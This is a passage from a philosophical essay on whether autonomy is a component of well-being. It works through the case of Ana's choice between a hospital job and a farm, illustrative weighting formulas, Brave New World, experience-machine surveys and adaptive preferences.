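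Wall acknowledges that he assumes autonomy is a component of well-being without arguing for it. His paper is about which options people would need if the assumption were true. Following Robert Nozick, he also supposes that some goods have no single correct ranking. For example, there may be no correct answer to whether a life with more friendship is better than one with more self-direction. In that case, Ana's friends can't call the life she has picked worse, even though they can call it less happy. Nozick thought that the pattern a person makes out of such goods is valuable in its own right.

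The legal philosopher Joseph Raz is the usual source for the idea that an autonomous person is part author of her own life, with circumstances also shaping it. Raz thinks that well-being consists in the wholehearted and successful pursuit of worthwhile goals, and that the longer and more deeply people have committed themselves to a project, the harder it is for them to replace it with another. So if others close off someone's projects, they take away the life she has chosen, and offering her different projects won't make up for it. Wall gives the example of a man who has built his life around a family farm and loses it because the market has turned against small farms. A long list of other available jobs wouldn't give him back what he needs to live on his own terms.

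Raz's argument against interfering with Ana would be far stronger if she had farmed for ten years. So far she has spent only two summers on a farm and much longer at the hospital. Hooker also quotes a passage in which Raz allows that people can live well through activities they never chose, as long as they direct themselves in those activities and don't resent them. If Ana's friends kept her at the hospital and she came to do the work wholeheartedly, Raz could say that she was doing well. His view therefore gives a powerful reason not to disrupt the life someone already leads, but a weaker reason to let her start another.

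### Is it really happiness, desire or respect?

Most people who hear about Ana will feel that she should be the one to decide. Three other explanations could account for that feeling without assuming that autonomy is good for her in itself, regardless of what she wants.

Hedonists value autonomy only as a means to happiness. They can respond to Hooker's comparison of two lives that we have learned to associate control with happiness, and can't stop making that association just because we are told the two lives are equally happy.

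That is a fair suspicion, and another imaginary case won't remove it. But hedonism has consequences that are hard to accept. If Marta hides the landowner's letter and Ana, who never finds out, lives a little more happily at the hospital, a hedonist has to say that Marta has only benefited her. The hedonist can still condemn Marta for other reasons, such as the harm that lying usually does, but can't say Ana has lost anything.

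The hedonist also can't easily defend Ana's choice by pointing out that she would welcome the tiring evenings. *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), a paper for a workshop on well-being, defines a pleasure as an experience that the person wants, while having it, because of how it feels. An artist who finds creative work acutely stressful might still want the experience because she thinks it valuable, but that wouldn't make it a pleasure. If Ana welcomes her tiredness only because the work is her own, her tiredness isn't a pleasure either.

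Desire theorists can say that choosing is good for Ana, but only because she wants to choose. Heathwood defends this position with a story about Charlie, who reads in a philosophy journal that freedom is good for people whether or not they want it. Charlie moves to a state with higher speed limits to get more freedom. He never wants to drive faster, doesn't care that he is allowed to, and gets nothing else out of the move. Charlie decides that he is no better off, and Heathwood agrees.

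The example is a little unfair to a view like Wall's, which doesn't hold that every extra option is good for us. Wall says that options won't serve a person's autonomy if none of them engages him, however good they are. A speed limit also has little to do with whether Charlie runs his own life. A better test would be someone who has no interest in running his life and is content for his sister to choose his job, his home and his friends. Heathwood would say that this man loses nothing, while Wall would say that he loses something whether he minds or not.

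Heathwood thinks a benefit must be something the person wants, likes or cares about, or a means to such a thing. He takes this to be a basic truth and admits that he can't derive it from anything deeper. Hooker offers the counterexample of a woman who resents a relationship for years and then comes to see that it was one of the most important things in her life. Hooker thinks it was good for her all along, and would have been even if she had never realised it. If Hooker is right, autonomy could also be good for someone who doesn't care about it. A desire theorist might answer that the relationship satisfied other desires of hers, such as a wish not to be alone.

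This dispute changes very little in Ana's case, because a desire theorist can agree with Wall that she gains something by choosing. Heathwood says that only things that genuinely appeal to us make us better off, and that doing something voluntarily isn't enough, but the farm does appeal to Ana. He also discusses a revision of the theory that counts only the desires people would have if they knew all the facts, and Ana still wants the farm after hearing the prediction.

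The third explanation is that the decision is Ana's to make, whether or not making it benefits her. Darwall accepts that autonomy plays a role in the well-being of adults, but he thinks that what people value often differs from what benefits them. Environmentalists, for example, work tirelessly for results that will come long after they are dead, and it is hard to believe that they benefit from these results as much as they care about them. Their projects still give other people a reason not to interfere.

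Darwall suspects that this claim to decide for oneself is the real attraction of theories that base moral and political choices on people's preferences. In his view, people feel that everyone should have something like a vote in their own affairs, and then mistake this feeling for a view about what is good for them.

We can test how much of our reaction this explains by using a case in which nobody treats anyone with disrespect. Raz imagined a man in a pit with just enough food and water to stay alive. If he fell in by accident, nobody has wronged him, yet he can't lead his life on his own terms. If autonomy mattered only as a claim on other people, he would have lost no autonomy that mattered. But he is also miserable and wants to get out, so hedonists and desire theorists can explain what is wrong without appealing to autonomy. The person who mistakenly thought he had several options is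 a better test, because until he learns the truth he is as happy as he would have been anyway, he has what he wanted and nobody has insulted him. But the loss is also much harder to feel in that case, and our original reaction weakens the more carefully we remove happiness, desire and respect. Some of it does seem to remain, which suggests that autonomy is a component of well-being, though perhaps a smaller one than people's first reaction to Ana's case would imply.

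Wall also asks whether losing an option to another person's interference harms someone's autonomy more than losing it to an accident. He thinks the difference is small if the person is a stranger. It can be large if the person is a spouse or an employer, because we usually exercise autonomy among other people, and unjustified interference makes whatever we later do with them worse. Ana would lose the same option whether a flood or her friends of twenty years took the farm, but if her friends took it, every later evening with them would be a little worse.

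### Does it matter what one chooses?

Raz holds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue the good, which would limit all these arguments. In his example, as Wall presents it, a man spends his time on a beach doing something pointless with pebbles. Raz thinks the man must believe there is something good about this. Since there isn't, succeeding at it does nothing for his well-being, even though he chose it for himself.

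Wall largely agrees, but he thinks the condition is less restrictive than it looks. Having a worthless option can be good for someone who deliberately turns it down for something better. People can also pursue good things in bad ways. In a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, the painter Gauguin abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Wall thinks this choice could make Gauguin's life better for him, even though it wrongs his family, because the painting is worthwhile.

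Most importantly for Ana, the goal has to be good, but it needn't be the best one available. If autonomy had value only when people chose the best option, it could never be a reason to let someone choose a worse one. Growing food for a living is clearly worthwhile, so Ana meets the condition even if the hospital would be better.

The condition is open to dispute. Raz thinks a good like friendship or knowledge benefits someone only in combination with the right attitudes and intentions. Hooker agrees that the best life combines all of these, but thinks each good is worth something by itself. On Hooker's view, the man with the pebbles would gain a little from running his own life, even though he was wasting it.

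### Is the ideal culturally narrow?

Critics have argued that philosophers who emphasise autonomy so heavily leave too little room for attachment to other people, loyalty to a group, tradition and community, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *normative dimensions of autonomy*. Mill's view of custom is open to this criticism. He wrote that most of the world has no history, properly speaking, because custom rules there completely. He said this was true of "the whole East" and that China had stood still for thousands of years. His argument that individuality drives social progress relies on this bad history, but the argument about exercising one's judgement doesn't, because it concerns what choosing does for the person who chooses.

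The usual reply is that autonomy doesn't require anyone to live alone or break with tradition. Mill treated customs as evidence of what people had learned from experience, and he thought it better to follow a custom intelligently than blindly. Wall adds that people who have built their lives around a tradition can live on their own terms only if it survives, so rapid economic or cultural change can damage their autonomy. The four-country study by Chirkov and colleagues also supports this reply, although it concerns willingness more than choice.

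How far this reply goes depends on what autonomy requires. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think that a person can autonomously commit herself to any kind of life, even a slave's, while others think that she must at least value autonomy. The first group can accept a very wide range of lives as autonomous. Wall can't accept as many, because he thinks that people must keep choosing and have options to choose from. He says that the Old Order Amish, a traditional Christian community, presumably don't give their members enough options.

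An Amish woman may be content and much loved but never have had any other life open to her. Wall's view implies that she lacks something good, but not that her life is worse than Ana's, since autonomy is only one good among several and she may have far more friendship. This makes his view much less offensive, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks her life lacks nothing. Hooker's second premise rests on a judgement about which of two lives is better, and people elsewhere may judge differently from philosophers in Reading and Arizona.

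### Weighing Ana's autonomy against her happiness

If autonomy is a component of well-being, it still has to be weighed against happiness. A simple formula makes it easier to see how. Let H be Ana's happiness and A her autonomy, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and let W be her well-being:

W = H + 0.5A

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these things for Ana. A full list would also include friendship and achievement. The weight of 0.5 means that two points of autonomy are worth one point of happiness.

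Suppose that if Ana leaves freely, H is 6 and A is 6, so W is 9. If her friends block her, she is happier, with H at 7, but A falls to 3 and W is 8.5. Her autonomy doesn't fall to zero because she still runs the rest of her life. If her friends instead give her good advice and she freely decides to stay, H is 7 and A is 6, so W is 10.

On these numbers, Ana is worse off if she is kept at the hospital than if she leaves, even though she would be happier staying. She is best off if she stays by her own choice. Autonomy therefore counts in favour of her making the decision, whether she chooses the hospital or the farm, which gives her friends a reason to advise her as well as they can and then let her decide.

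The first result depends on how much weight autonomy gets. Blocking her adds one point of happiness and takes away three points of autonomy, so leaving is better for her only if a point of autonomy is worth more than a third of a point of happiness. A hedonist gives autonomy no weight, so blocking her scores 7 and letting her go scores 6.

It also depends on which of Wall's readings we use. If all that matters is that Ana chose, she has the same autonomy whether she leaves or freely stays. If autonomy requires her to go on choosing, she may have more of it on the farm, where she would direct her own work. If A on the farm rises to 8, W becomes 10, the same as if she had freely stayed.

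Autonomy might not add up in a straight line, either. The table shows what happens to the three outcomes under some other assumptions.

| How autonomy counts | Leaves freely | Blocked | Stays freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every point is worth 0.5 | 9 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Nothing counts below 4, but every point counts once A reaches 4 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| Only the points above 4 count | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Points above 4 add nothing | 8 | 8.5 | 9 |
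| Autonomy only multiplies happiness: W = H × (1 + 0.1A) | 9.6 | 9.1 | 11.2 |

The two middle rows both use a threshold of 4 but apply it differently. If a life has to contain a certain amount of autonomy before any of it counts, blocking Ana is very bad for her, because it takes her below the threshold and her remaining autonomy no longer benefits her. If only the autonomy above the threshold counts, blocking her and letting her go are equally good for her.

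In the fourth row, no one can benefit from more than four points of autonomy. Wall leaves open the possibility of such a limit. With this limit, blocking Ana is better for her than letting her leave, because she wasn't benefiting from two of the three points she loses. Hooker holds the milder view that each further amount of a good adds less to a life that already has plenty of it. On that view, overruling one decision would harm Ana less than it would harm someone who hardly ever got to decide anything.

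Raz's condition can change the result too. Suppose Ana wanted to leave to split pebbles on a beach, and would be as happy doing that as on the farm. The three points of autonomy at stake would then add nothing to her well-being, so leaving would be worth 7.5, compared with 8.5 if her friends blocked her.

In the last row of the table, autonomy has no value of its own but makes happiness more valuable. (The totals in that row can be compared only with each other.) Ana's outcomes stay in the same order, but this would change if she were much less happy. Suppose H were 1 on the farm and 2 if her friends blocked her, with A still at 6 and 3. Adding autonomy to happiness gives 4 for leaving and 3.5 for being blocked, so she should still go. Multiplying gives 1.6 and 2.6, so she would be better off if they stopped her. If H were zero on the farm, choosing it for herself would add nothing. Hooker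 would object to that, because he thinks knowledge and achievement benefit people even when they bring no pleasure, and he regards autonomy as the same kind of good.

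## What does Brave New World show about engineered contentment?

If Ana's friends took one decision away from her, she would still run the rest of her life. In *Brave New World*, Huxley (1932) imagined a government that makes nearly every important decision for everyone and leaves people pleased with the result. The novel is the best-known picture of engineered contentment, satisfaction produced by shaping people to like what they are given. Nicol remarks in *Brave New World at 75* that commentators who worry about biotechnology invoke the novel's title almost by reflex.

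The characters in Brave New World have plenty of pleasure, but their lives still seem dreadful, so many readers think the novel refutes hedonism. But the World State that governs them takes away so much besides autonomy that their lives could seem dreadful for several reasons.

### How the World State makes people content

The story takes place 632 years after the first Model T Ford. Nobody has parents. Technicians fertilise eggs in a hatchery, grow the embryos in bottles and sort them into five castes. Alphas, the highest caste, do intellectual work, and Epsilons, the lowest, do the most menial jobs. In the three lower castes, one egg can yield up to ninety-six identical twins. The technicians also give lower-caste embryos less oxygen, which stunts the brain first.

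They then condition the embryos for their future work. Future miners and steelworkers in the tropics pass through alternating hot and cool tunnels, with painful X-rays in the cool ones, so that they develop a horror of cold. The hatchery's Director tells his students that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do".

Conditioning continues after birth. Nurses put eight-month-old Delta babies in front of roses and picture books, wait until they are happily playing, and then set off a siren and electrify the floor. After two hundred such lessons, the Deltas will hate books and flowers for life. Sleep-teaching is subtler. While Beta children nap, loudspeakers under their pillows whisper that Alphas work much harder, that Gammas are stupid and that it is lovely to be a Beta. The children hear this 120 times a session, three sessions a week, for thirty months. The Director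 boasts that even the adult mind that "judges and desires and decides" consists of the state's suggestions.

The World State makes people content both by giving them what they want and by making them want what they have. It has abolished marriage and family, because strong attachments lead to strong desires that may go unmet, and it encourages promiscuity. When one of the rulers asks some students whether they have ever had to wait long for something, the longest wait any of them can remember is that of a boy who waited nearly four weeks for a girl. People stay youthful into old age and are hardly ever alone. If anything still upsets them, they take soma, a drug that lifts their mood and leaves no hangover. A compulsory monthly treatment floods their bodies with adrenalin so that nobody misses fear and rage.

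Some of this conditioning serves industry rather than the citizens. Lower-caste people used to love nature, but looking at primroses costs nothing, so the planners taught them to hate the countryside and love country sports, which require transport and elaborate equipment. This isn't paternalism, since the purpose is to keep factories busy. The citizens' happiness also serves production, because contented workers keep the machines running.

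### What Mond and the Savage disagree about

Mustapha Mond, one of the World State's ten Controllers, makes the case for it in chapters 16 and 17. He is arguing with the Savage, a young man who grew up reading Shakespeare on a reservation in New Mexico. The police have arrested the Savage and two discontented Alphas, Bernard Marx and Helmholtz Watson, after the Savage threw away the soma ration of a crowd of Deltas.

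Mond has read the books he bans, and he agrees that *Othello* is better than the "feelies", films that the audience can feel as well as see. He was once a good physicist, and he admits that what now passes for science is like a cookery book to which nobody may add a recipe. Religion is gone too. But he says the citizens "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get", and he thinks this is worth what has been lost.

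The Savage asks why the state doesn't make everyone an Alpha. Mond answers by describing the Cyprus experiment. The Controllers cleared the island, settled it with 22,000 Alphas, gave them farms and factories and left them to govern themselves. The Alphas farmed the land badly and went on strike in the factories. Everyone with a low-grade job schemed for a better one, and everyone with a good job schemed to keep it. Within six years they were fighting a civil war. After 19,000 of them had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again.

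Even if the Cyprus experiment had really taken place, it would prove less than Mond thinks. The state had bred and conditioned the settlers for high-grade work, but some of them had to do the low-grade work. They would have had less to fight about if machines had done it, and Mond admits that his Inventions Office has thousands of unused plans for saving labour. He says that using them would be cruel to the workers, because when the Controllers put all of Ireland on a four-hour day, the extra leisure led only to unrest and more soma. But the Irish had grown up in a society that trained them to hate solitude and gave them nothing to do with free time except consume. Both experiments show that people bred and conditioned for the World State do badly outside its arrangements, but not how people would do without that breeding and conditioning.

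Mond treats dissenters more mildly than one might expect. He sends them to islands, where they can live among other people who have become too individual for the community. He calls this a reward, and he nearly went himself. When his superiors caught him doing real physics, they let him choose between continuing it on an island and working toward becoming a Controller. He gave up science to serve other people's happiness, and he sometimes regrets it. Helmholtz, a gifted writer of propaganda who wants to write something better, chooses the Falkland Islands because he thinks bad weather will help. Like Ana, he gives up comfort for work of his own. So the World State allows a few Alphas the kind of choice it denies everyone else, but only after they have become a nuisance, and they can't choose to stay.

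At the end of the debate, the Savage says he doesn't want comfort. He wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond replies that the Savage is claiming "the right to be unhappy", and adds the right to grow old and ugly, go hungry, catch typhoid and suffer unspeakable pain. After a long silence the Savage claims them all, and Mond shrugs and tells him he is welcome to them.

Mond's list is a debating trick because it treats disease as part of the freedom the Savage wants. Someone can claim a right to run her own life without asking for typhoid, and a government can cure typhoid without choosing anybody's work or friends. The Savage accepts the list because he half believes that suffering is good for people, but others can want the freedom without sharing that belief.

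### Are the citizens badly off, or has the state wronged them?

The Savage's claim to a right to be unhappy is about what others may do to him. It doesn't imply that he would be better off unhappy or that the citizens are badly off. A hedonist could therefore think the citizens have excellent lives and still say the state had no right to engineer their contentment.

Earlier in the argument, the Savage makes a point about well-being by comparing two versions of Edmund, the villain of *King Lear*. One is dying of his wounds, and the other is sitting in an armchair with a girl, chewing gum and watching the feelies. The Savage suggests that the second Edmund has been punished just as heavily, because his pleasures have degraded him. Mond asks what position he has been degraded from, since he is a perfect citizen by the World State's standards. The Savage quotes Shakespeare to argue that a thing's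 value doesn't depend only on somebody wanting it. An objective-list theorist would say much the same. Mond thinks that this is going rather far, and that you have to stick to one set of standards.

The claim to a right also fits some characters better than others. The Savage can say that the state would wrong him by conditioning him now, because it would override a will he already has. Lenina Crowne, a hatchery worker, has never had a will that conditioning didn't shape. When Bernard asks if she wishes she were free, she says that she is free to have the most wonderful time. If the state wronged her, it did so before she could object, and she would now object to anyone who tried to undo it. The Savage overlooks this difficulty when he acts as a paternalist himself and throws away the Deltas' soma for their own good.

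### Would the loss of autonomy be enough by itself?

The argument that readers draw from the novel has two premises:

1. If hedonism is true, the citizens of the World State, who have more pleasure and less pain than almost anyone alive today, have better lives than almost anyone alive today.
2. They don't have better lives than that.
3. So hedonism is false.

The second premise is hard to deny, but it could be true because of the castes, the lost art and science, the shallow relationships or the drug. To find out what autonomy contributes, we have to imagine the society without these other faults and see whether the lives still seem worse.

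The castes are the most obviously shocking part, though a hedonist can object to them too. An Epsilon who operates a lift is overjoyed when it reaches the roof and he sees the sunshine, but a loudspeaker orders him down and he sinks back into a stupor. He would plainly be happier if he could stay up there. We can imagine a version of this society in which machines do the menial work and everyone has a good mind and an equal share of resources. People study real physics, read *Othello* with understanding, fall deeply in love and bring up children. This version doesn't need soma either, since the novel already includes Benito Hoover, a man so cheerful that people think he could have managed without it.

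Suppose Vera lives in this improved World State. Before she was born, planners decided that she would be a physicist, live by the sea and marry Tom, and they shaped her to love all three. They also shaped Tom to love her. Nora lives somewhere else and is equally happy, with the same kind of work and an equally good marriage. But Nora tried law before she found physics, and turned down another man before she married. Is Vera's life worse for her than Nora's is for Nora?

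Vera's life does seem to lack something, because she has had so little part in deciding what it would be. But that lack is small compared with the horror of the original novel, most of which disappeared along with the castes, the feelies and the drug. Hedonists will say nothing is missing. Many desire theorists will agree, because Vera, unlike Ana, has no unmet wish to choose for herself. Desire theorists can find a loss only if they discount desires that somebody else has planted, and to do that they need a test of whether a desire is a person's own.

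The comparison isn't perfect either, because the planners can't remove all of Vera's autonomy and leave the other goods as they were. A real physicist has to question what she has learned, which is why Mond restricts science. If the planners let Vera think for herself in the laboratory, she may start to wonder about Tom, but if they don't, her physics will be poorer than Nora's. Her loss may look small partly because she has kept a fair amount of autonomy.

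Even a small loss of well-being would refute hedonism, since Vera and Nora are equally happy. But it wouldn't show that contented people with little autonomy are worse off overall than the rest of us. Under the formula used for Ana, W = H + 0.5A, she scores 9 if she leaves for the farm, with 6 each for happiness and autonomy. A citizen of the World State with 9 for happiness and 1 for autonomy would score 9.5. Because he has three more points of happiness and five fewer of autonomy, Ana scores higher only if a point of autonomy is worth more than 0.6 of a point of happiness. If autonomy counts for nothing until it reaches 4, they tie at 9. If it multiplies happiness instead, he still scores higher, by 9.9 to 9.6.

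These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the second premise requires. Someone who is sure that the citizens fare worse than Ana must either give autonomy great weight or appeal to the love, art and knowledge the citizens have lost. So the novel is a good argument that happiness isn't everything, but a much weaker one that autonomy outweighs it.

### The hedonist's reply, and Huxley's second thoughts

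David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, replied to the novel in his essay "Brave New World?", written in 2000 and reprinted in his collection *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017). His simplest point is that the World State isn't very happy. Bernard is chronically discontented, Helmholtz is frustrated, and the Director is publicly humiliated. When the Savage goes off to live alone, crowds come for the fun of watching him suffer. If Pearce is right, the first premise of the argument fails, because a hedonist can call the World State a poor society by hedonism's own standard.

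Pearce also denies that engineered happiness must resemble the novel's version. In the section *False Happiness*, he calls it naive to suppose that the happiness of our remote descendants will be false or shallow, and he doubts that we can learn much about it from one fictional drug. Under *Philistine*, he questions whether artistic genius depends on inner torment. He observes that mildly euphoric people tend to think faster and have more ideas, so a very happy society might be far from stagnant. The view that universal bliss engineered by science is inherently wrong rests, he argues in *Things Go Wrong*, on "obscure metaphysics as well as questionable ethics".

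These are good replies to the novel as a prediction. They also resemble the changes that produced Vera, since Pearce's happy people would have art, ideas and lively minds. But they don't settle whether Vera is missing anything, because Pearce's improvements are compatible with very different amounts of autonomy. An adult who decides to have her own mood raised, and can reverse the decision, is running her own life, but a child whose designers have settled what she will love is not, however deep and creative her happiness is. To defend designing such a child, a hedonist has to say that Vera loses nothing and explain our reaction some other way, perhaps as distrust of the planners, since real governments with that much power have rarely made anyone happy.

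In *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, a reply to the essay, McCormick objects that only people with money can get genetic engineering, so it would mostly benefit those who are already well off. This objection about fairness would disappear if everyone could have the treatment, but Vera's case would remain.

Huxley came to think that the novel offered too few alternatives, and in a 1946 foreword he called this its most serious defect. The Savage can choose only between an insane life in the World State and a primitive life on the reservation, which is hardly less odd. TIME's *New World Reconsidered* quotes a passage in which Huxley says that if he rewrote the book, he would add the possibility of sanity in a community of exiles and refugees. The community would have a decentralised economy and cooperative politics, and science and technology would serve people rather than people serving them.

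The foreword weakens Mond's case more than the Savage's. Huxley admits that he let the Savage speak more rationally than the character's upbringing would allow. But Mond's whole case is that people must choose between happiness and everything else, and Huxley no longer believed that when he wrote the foreword. If the third community he describes there is possible, then the citizens' happiness doesn't justify what the state did to them, since they might have been reasonably happy without it.

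In *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), Huxley wrote that he was "a good deal less optimistic" than when he wrote the novel. He had placed the "nightmare of total organization" centuries away, and he now thought it was very near. Most of the material first appeared in a newspaper as "Tyranny over the Mind", a title that shows what he feared most. But how soon such a society might arrive has no bearing on whether it would be bad for the people living in it.

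### What the experience machine adds

The best-known argument against hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose scientists could give you any experiences you liked by stimulating your brain while you floated in a tank. You would choose the programme in advance, and once inside you would believe that you were really writing a great novel, say, or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. Besides hedonism, his argument targets the broader view that only mental states make a life go better or worse, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls mental statism.

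The experience machine leaves your desires alone but cuts you off from reality. If you want to write a great novel, you go on wanting to, but you never write one. The World State alters Lenina's desires, but her friends, helicopter rides and rounds of Obstacle Golf are all real. So the machine tests whether it matters that our experiences are of something real, and Brave New World doesn't.

For the same reason, a desire theorist can easily explain why the machine is bad for you. Inside it, you don't get most of what you want. The World State is a harder case for desire theory, because its citizens do get what they want. The machine is also less useful than the World State as a test of autonomy. You choose to enter it and pick the programme, while Lenina never made a comparable choice. After that you make no real decisions, and Nozick found it especially disturbing that such machines would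 live our lives for us. Someone who refuses to plug in could be objecting to the unreality, to the loss of control or to both.

### Do people refuse because they value reality?

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the machine because they don't want to leave the life they have. This would be status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. To test this, he reversed the scenario in an experiment published in 2010. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to your door and explains that your brain has been plugged into an experience machine by mistake, and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. Would you like him to unplug you?

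If people care greatly about reality, they should choose to be unplugged from the machine. De Brigard's participants, all students, often chose to stay. When he told them that their real lives were as prisoners in a maximum-security jail, only 3 out of 24 wanted to be unplugged. This version proves little by itself, because someone can value reality but not enough to go to prison for it. In the more telling version, he told participants only that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, and 59 percent still preferred to stay. In a chapter titled *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds that risk aversion may affect these choices, and that people already find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life.

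Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's participants had a good reason to stay, since anyone who unplugs loses every relationship she has and must start again among strangers. When Smith put a similar question to a more varied group of people in two countries, with more emphasis on starting again, 71 percent said they would stay. *Experience machine experiments* explains that Smith thinks wanting to keep one's relationships may be rational, in which case the result isn't evidence of a bias. The result still counts against Nozick, because these people would rather keep friends who exist only in a program than have none in reality.

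Dan Weijers tried to separate the influences on people's answers. He had argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias was the best explanation for refusing to plug into the experience machine. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), he surveyed students in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's original story, 66 (84 percent) chose reality.

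He then changed the story in stages. He removed some irrelevant worries, such as how strange life in the machine might be, and the share choosing reality fell about 16 percentage points. It fell another 12 points when students judged what would be best for a stranger called Boris instead of for themselves. In the last version, Boris learns that he has already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, so neither option is the status quo. He also learns that nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. The share choosing reality fell a further 12 points, to a little under half.

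On these figures, status quo bias accounts for less than a third of the total drop in refusals, though that share might change if the stages came in a different order. The rest comes from other features of Nozick's story and from thinking about oneself. After all these changes, more than 40 percent of the students still chose reality for Boris, even though he would enjoy it less. Weijers concludes that his improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only mental states matter.

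That seems right about the overall choice, but students could make the same choice for different reasons. A student who sends Boris into the machine may think that reality is worth something but that his pleasures there are worth more. One who keeps him out may be thinking of his duties to other people, or may not trust the machine. We therefore can't tell from a roughly even vote how many students accept the hedonist claim that reality is worth nothing in itself.

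Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced Nozick's machine with a less alien offer, a pill that gives pleasant experiences. More people accepted the pill than the machine, and even more accepted a pill that improved their general functioning. Some of the resistance to Nozick's machine must therefore be to the tanks and electrodes. The popularity of the last pill is also consistent with people wanting to live their own lives better, and not only to feel better.

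In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Kneer and Haybron used scenarios without exotic technology. They varied a character's feelings and external conditions, then asked ordinary people whether the character was happy, was doing well or had a good life. Feelings had by far the largest influence on every answer. External conditions made no difference to whether most participants judged the character happy, but made some difference to whether they thought the character had a good life. Ordinary people seem to see happiness as the largest part of well-being but not all of it, which is close to the verdict on Vera.

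Some philosophers reply to all these surveys that trained philosophers judge thought experiments better than students do. But philosophers have usually learned about the experience machine as a refutation of hedonism, so their agreement with Nozick is not very independent.

In an earlier round of Weijers's survey, in 2011, the story said that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 75 of 124 students (60 percent) thought Boris should plug in. For the later round, Weijers changed the story so that people only felt as if they made autonomous decisions, and the figure dropped to a little over half. A drop is what one would expect if people care about autonomy, but the two rounds surveyed different students in different years, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The new wording also made Boris's struggles and goals in the machine unreal, so even a larger gap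 could have come from the loss of real achievement.

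## When is a desire that others have shaped still one's own?

A desire theorist can say that Vera is missing something only by discounting the desires her planners gave her. But every desire has causes outside the person who has it. Ana might never have wanted a farm if a farmer hadn't taken her on for two summers. If a desire stopped being someone's own whenever other people helped shape it, nobody would have any desires of her own. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) similarly argues that autonomy can't be the power to create one's desires from nothing, since nobody has that power. So if Vera's desires are less her own than Ana's, the reason must be how the planners shaped them, or what Vera can now do about them.

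### Adaptive preferences

In a fable by La Fontaine, a starving fox sees ripe grapes that he can't reach and decides that they are too green. The political theorist Jon Elster took the fable as his model for adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) uses them to raise a problem for utilitarians. If only satisfied wants count, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his preference is a strange reason for keeping them from him.

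In the fable, the fox adapts by coming to believe, falsely, that the grapes are sour, and one taste would correct him. He could instead have kept believing they were sweet but lost his appetite for them, and then he wouldn't have been mistaken about anything. Losing a desire isn't always bad. Stoics and Buddhists train themselves to want what they can have, and a violinist who injures her hand may be wise to stop longing to perform.

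Other cases are much harder to accept. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) describes someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen doesn't believe that the man's satisfaction is enough to show he is doing well. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum met women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme set out to raise their awareness.

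Sen explains this by distinguishing between being satisfied, desiring something and valuing it. A person can sensibly say that she still values something but has learned to be happy without it. Sen also thinks that desiring has the practical function of keeping our wants and aspirations realistic. A labourer with no prospect of schooling may therefore not desire it, even though she would value it. If so, an interviewer will learn more by asking what she values than by asking how satisfied she is.

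There is some evidence that how people report their health depends on what they are used to. In Indian surveys, according to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, wealthier people tend to report more illness than poorer people, although the poor have higher mortality and lower life expectancy. *‘In general, how do you feel today?’* describes Sen's influential view that disadvantaged people often fail to perceive or report ill health because of their social experience. Other researchers reply that people's own view of their health is still worth knowing, because it largely determines whether they seek treatment.

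These surveys measure what people notice, though, and reveal little about what they want. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may not know that she is ill, which makes her more like the fox who misjudges the grapes than the fox who no longer wants them.

### Khader's warning

The philosopher Serene Khader warns that once people have heard of adaptive preferences, they can easily start to disregard whatever the poor and oppressed say they want. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, she gives the example of a teenage girl who leaves school to marry the man her parents have proposed. The girl dreams of a career, but she has correctly judged that she can't have one. There are no decent jobs for girls who finish school, and marriage offers some security. An outsider may think she has learned to want too little, but she has adapted her choice to her options without changing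 her preferences.

Mistakes of this kind do harm. Khader says development projects that ignored women's wishes have increased women's workloads and their exposure to poverty and violence. Officials who assume that girls leave school for lack of ambition may never find out about the violence in the classroom. If they stop a girl from marrying, they may take away her only realistic way out of poverty.

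Khader also has a more general objection. Philosophers use the concept of autonomy to settle whose decisions other people must respect, so if oppression makes people less autonomous by definition, those whom society has treated worst will also have the weakest protection against paternalism. Some feminists of colour, including Patricia Hill Collins and Uma Narayan, have argued that oppressed people are if anything more autonomous, because they have had to learn how their society works and how to assert themselves in it.

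According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader still proposes that public institutions intervene when adaptive preferences are bad for people, in ways that respect their agency and serve their own deeply held desires to flourish. This proposal depends on separating whether a preference is bad for someone from whether it is her own. A woman who always eats last when food is short may have a preference that is both bad for her and her own. Tests of authenticity are supposed to determine only whether the preference is hers.

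### Endorsement on reflection

The most influential test, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, counts a desire as a person's own if, when she thinks about it, she wants to have it and wants it to be the one that moves her to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a smoker who enjoys lighting up but wishes he didn't want to. His craving isn't part of his authentic self, and he lacks autonomy over his smoking to the extent that he can't change the habit. A desire's origin doesn't affect whether it passes Frankfurt's test, so the fact that all desires have outside causes isn't a problem for the test.

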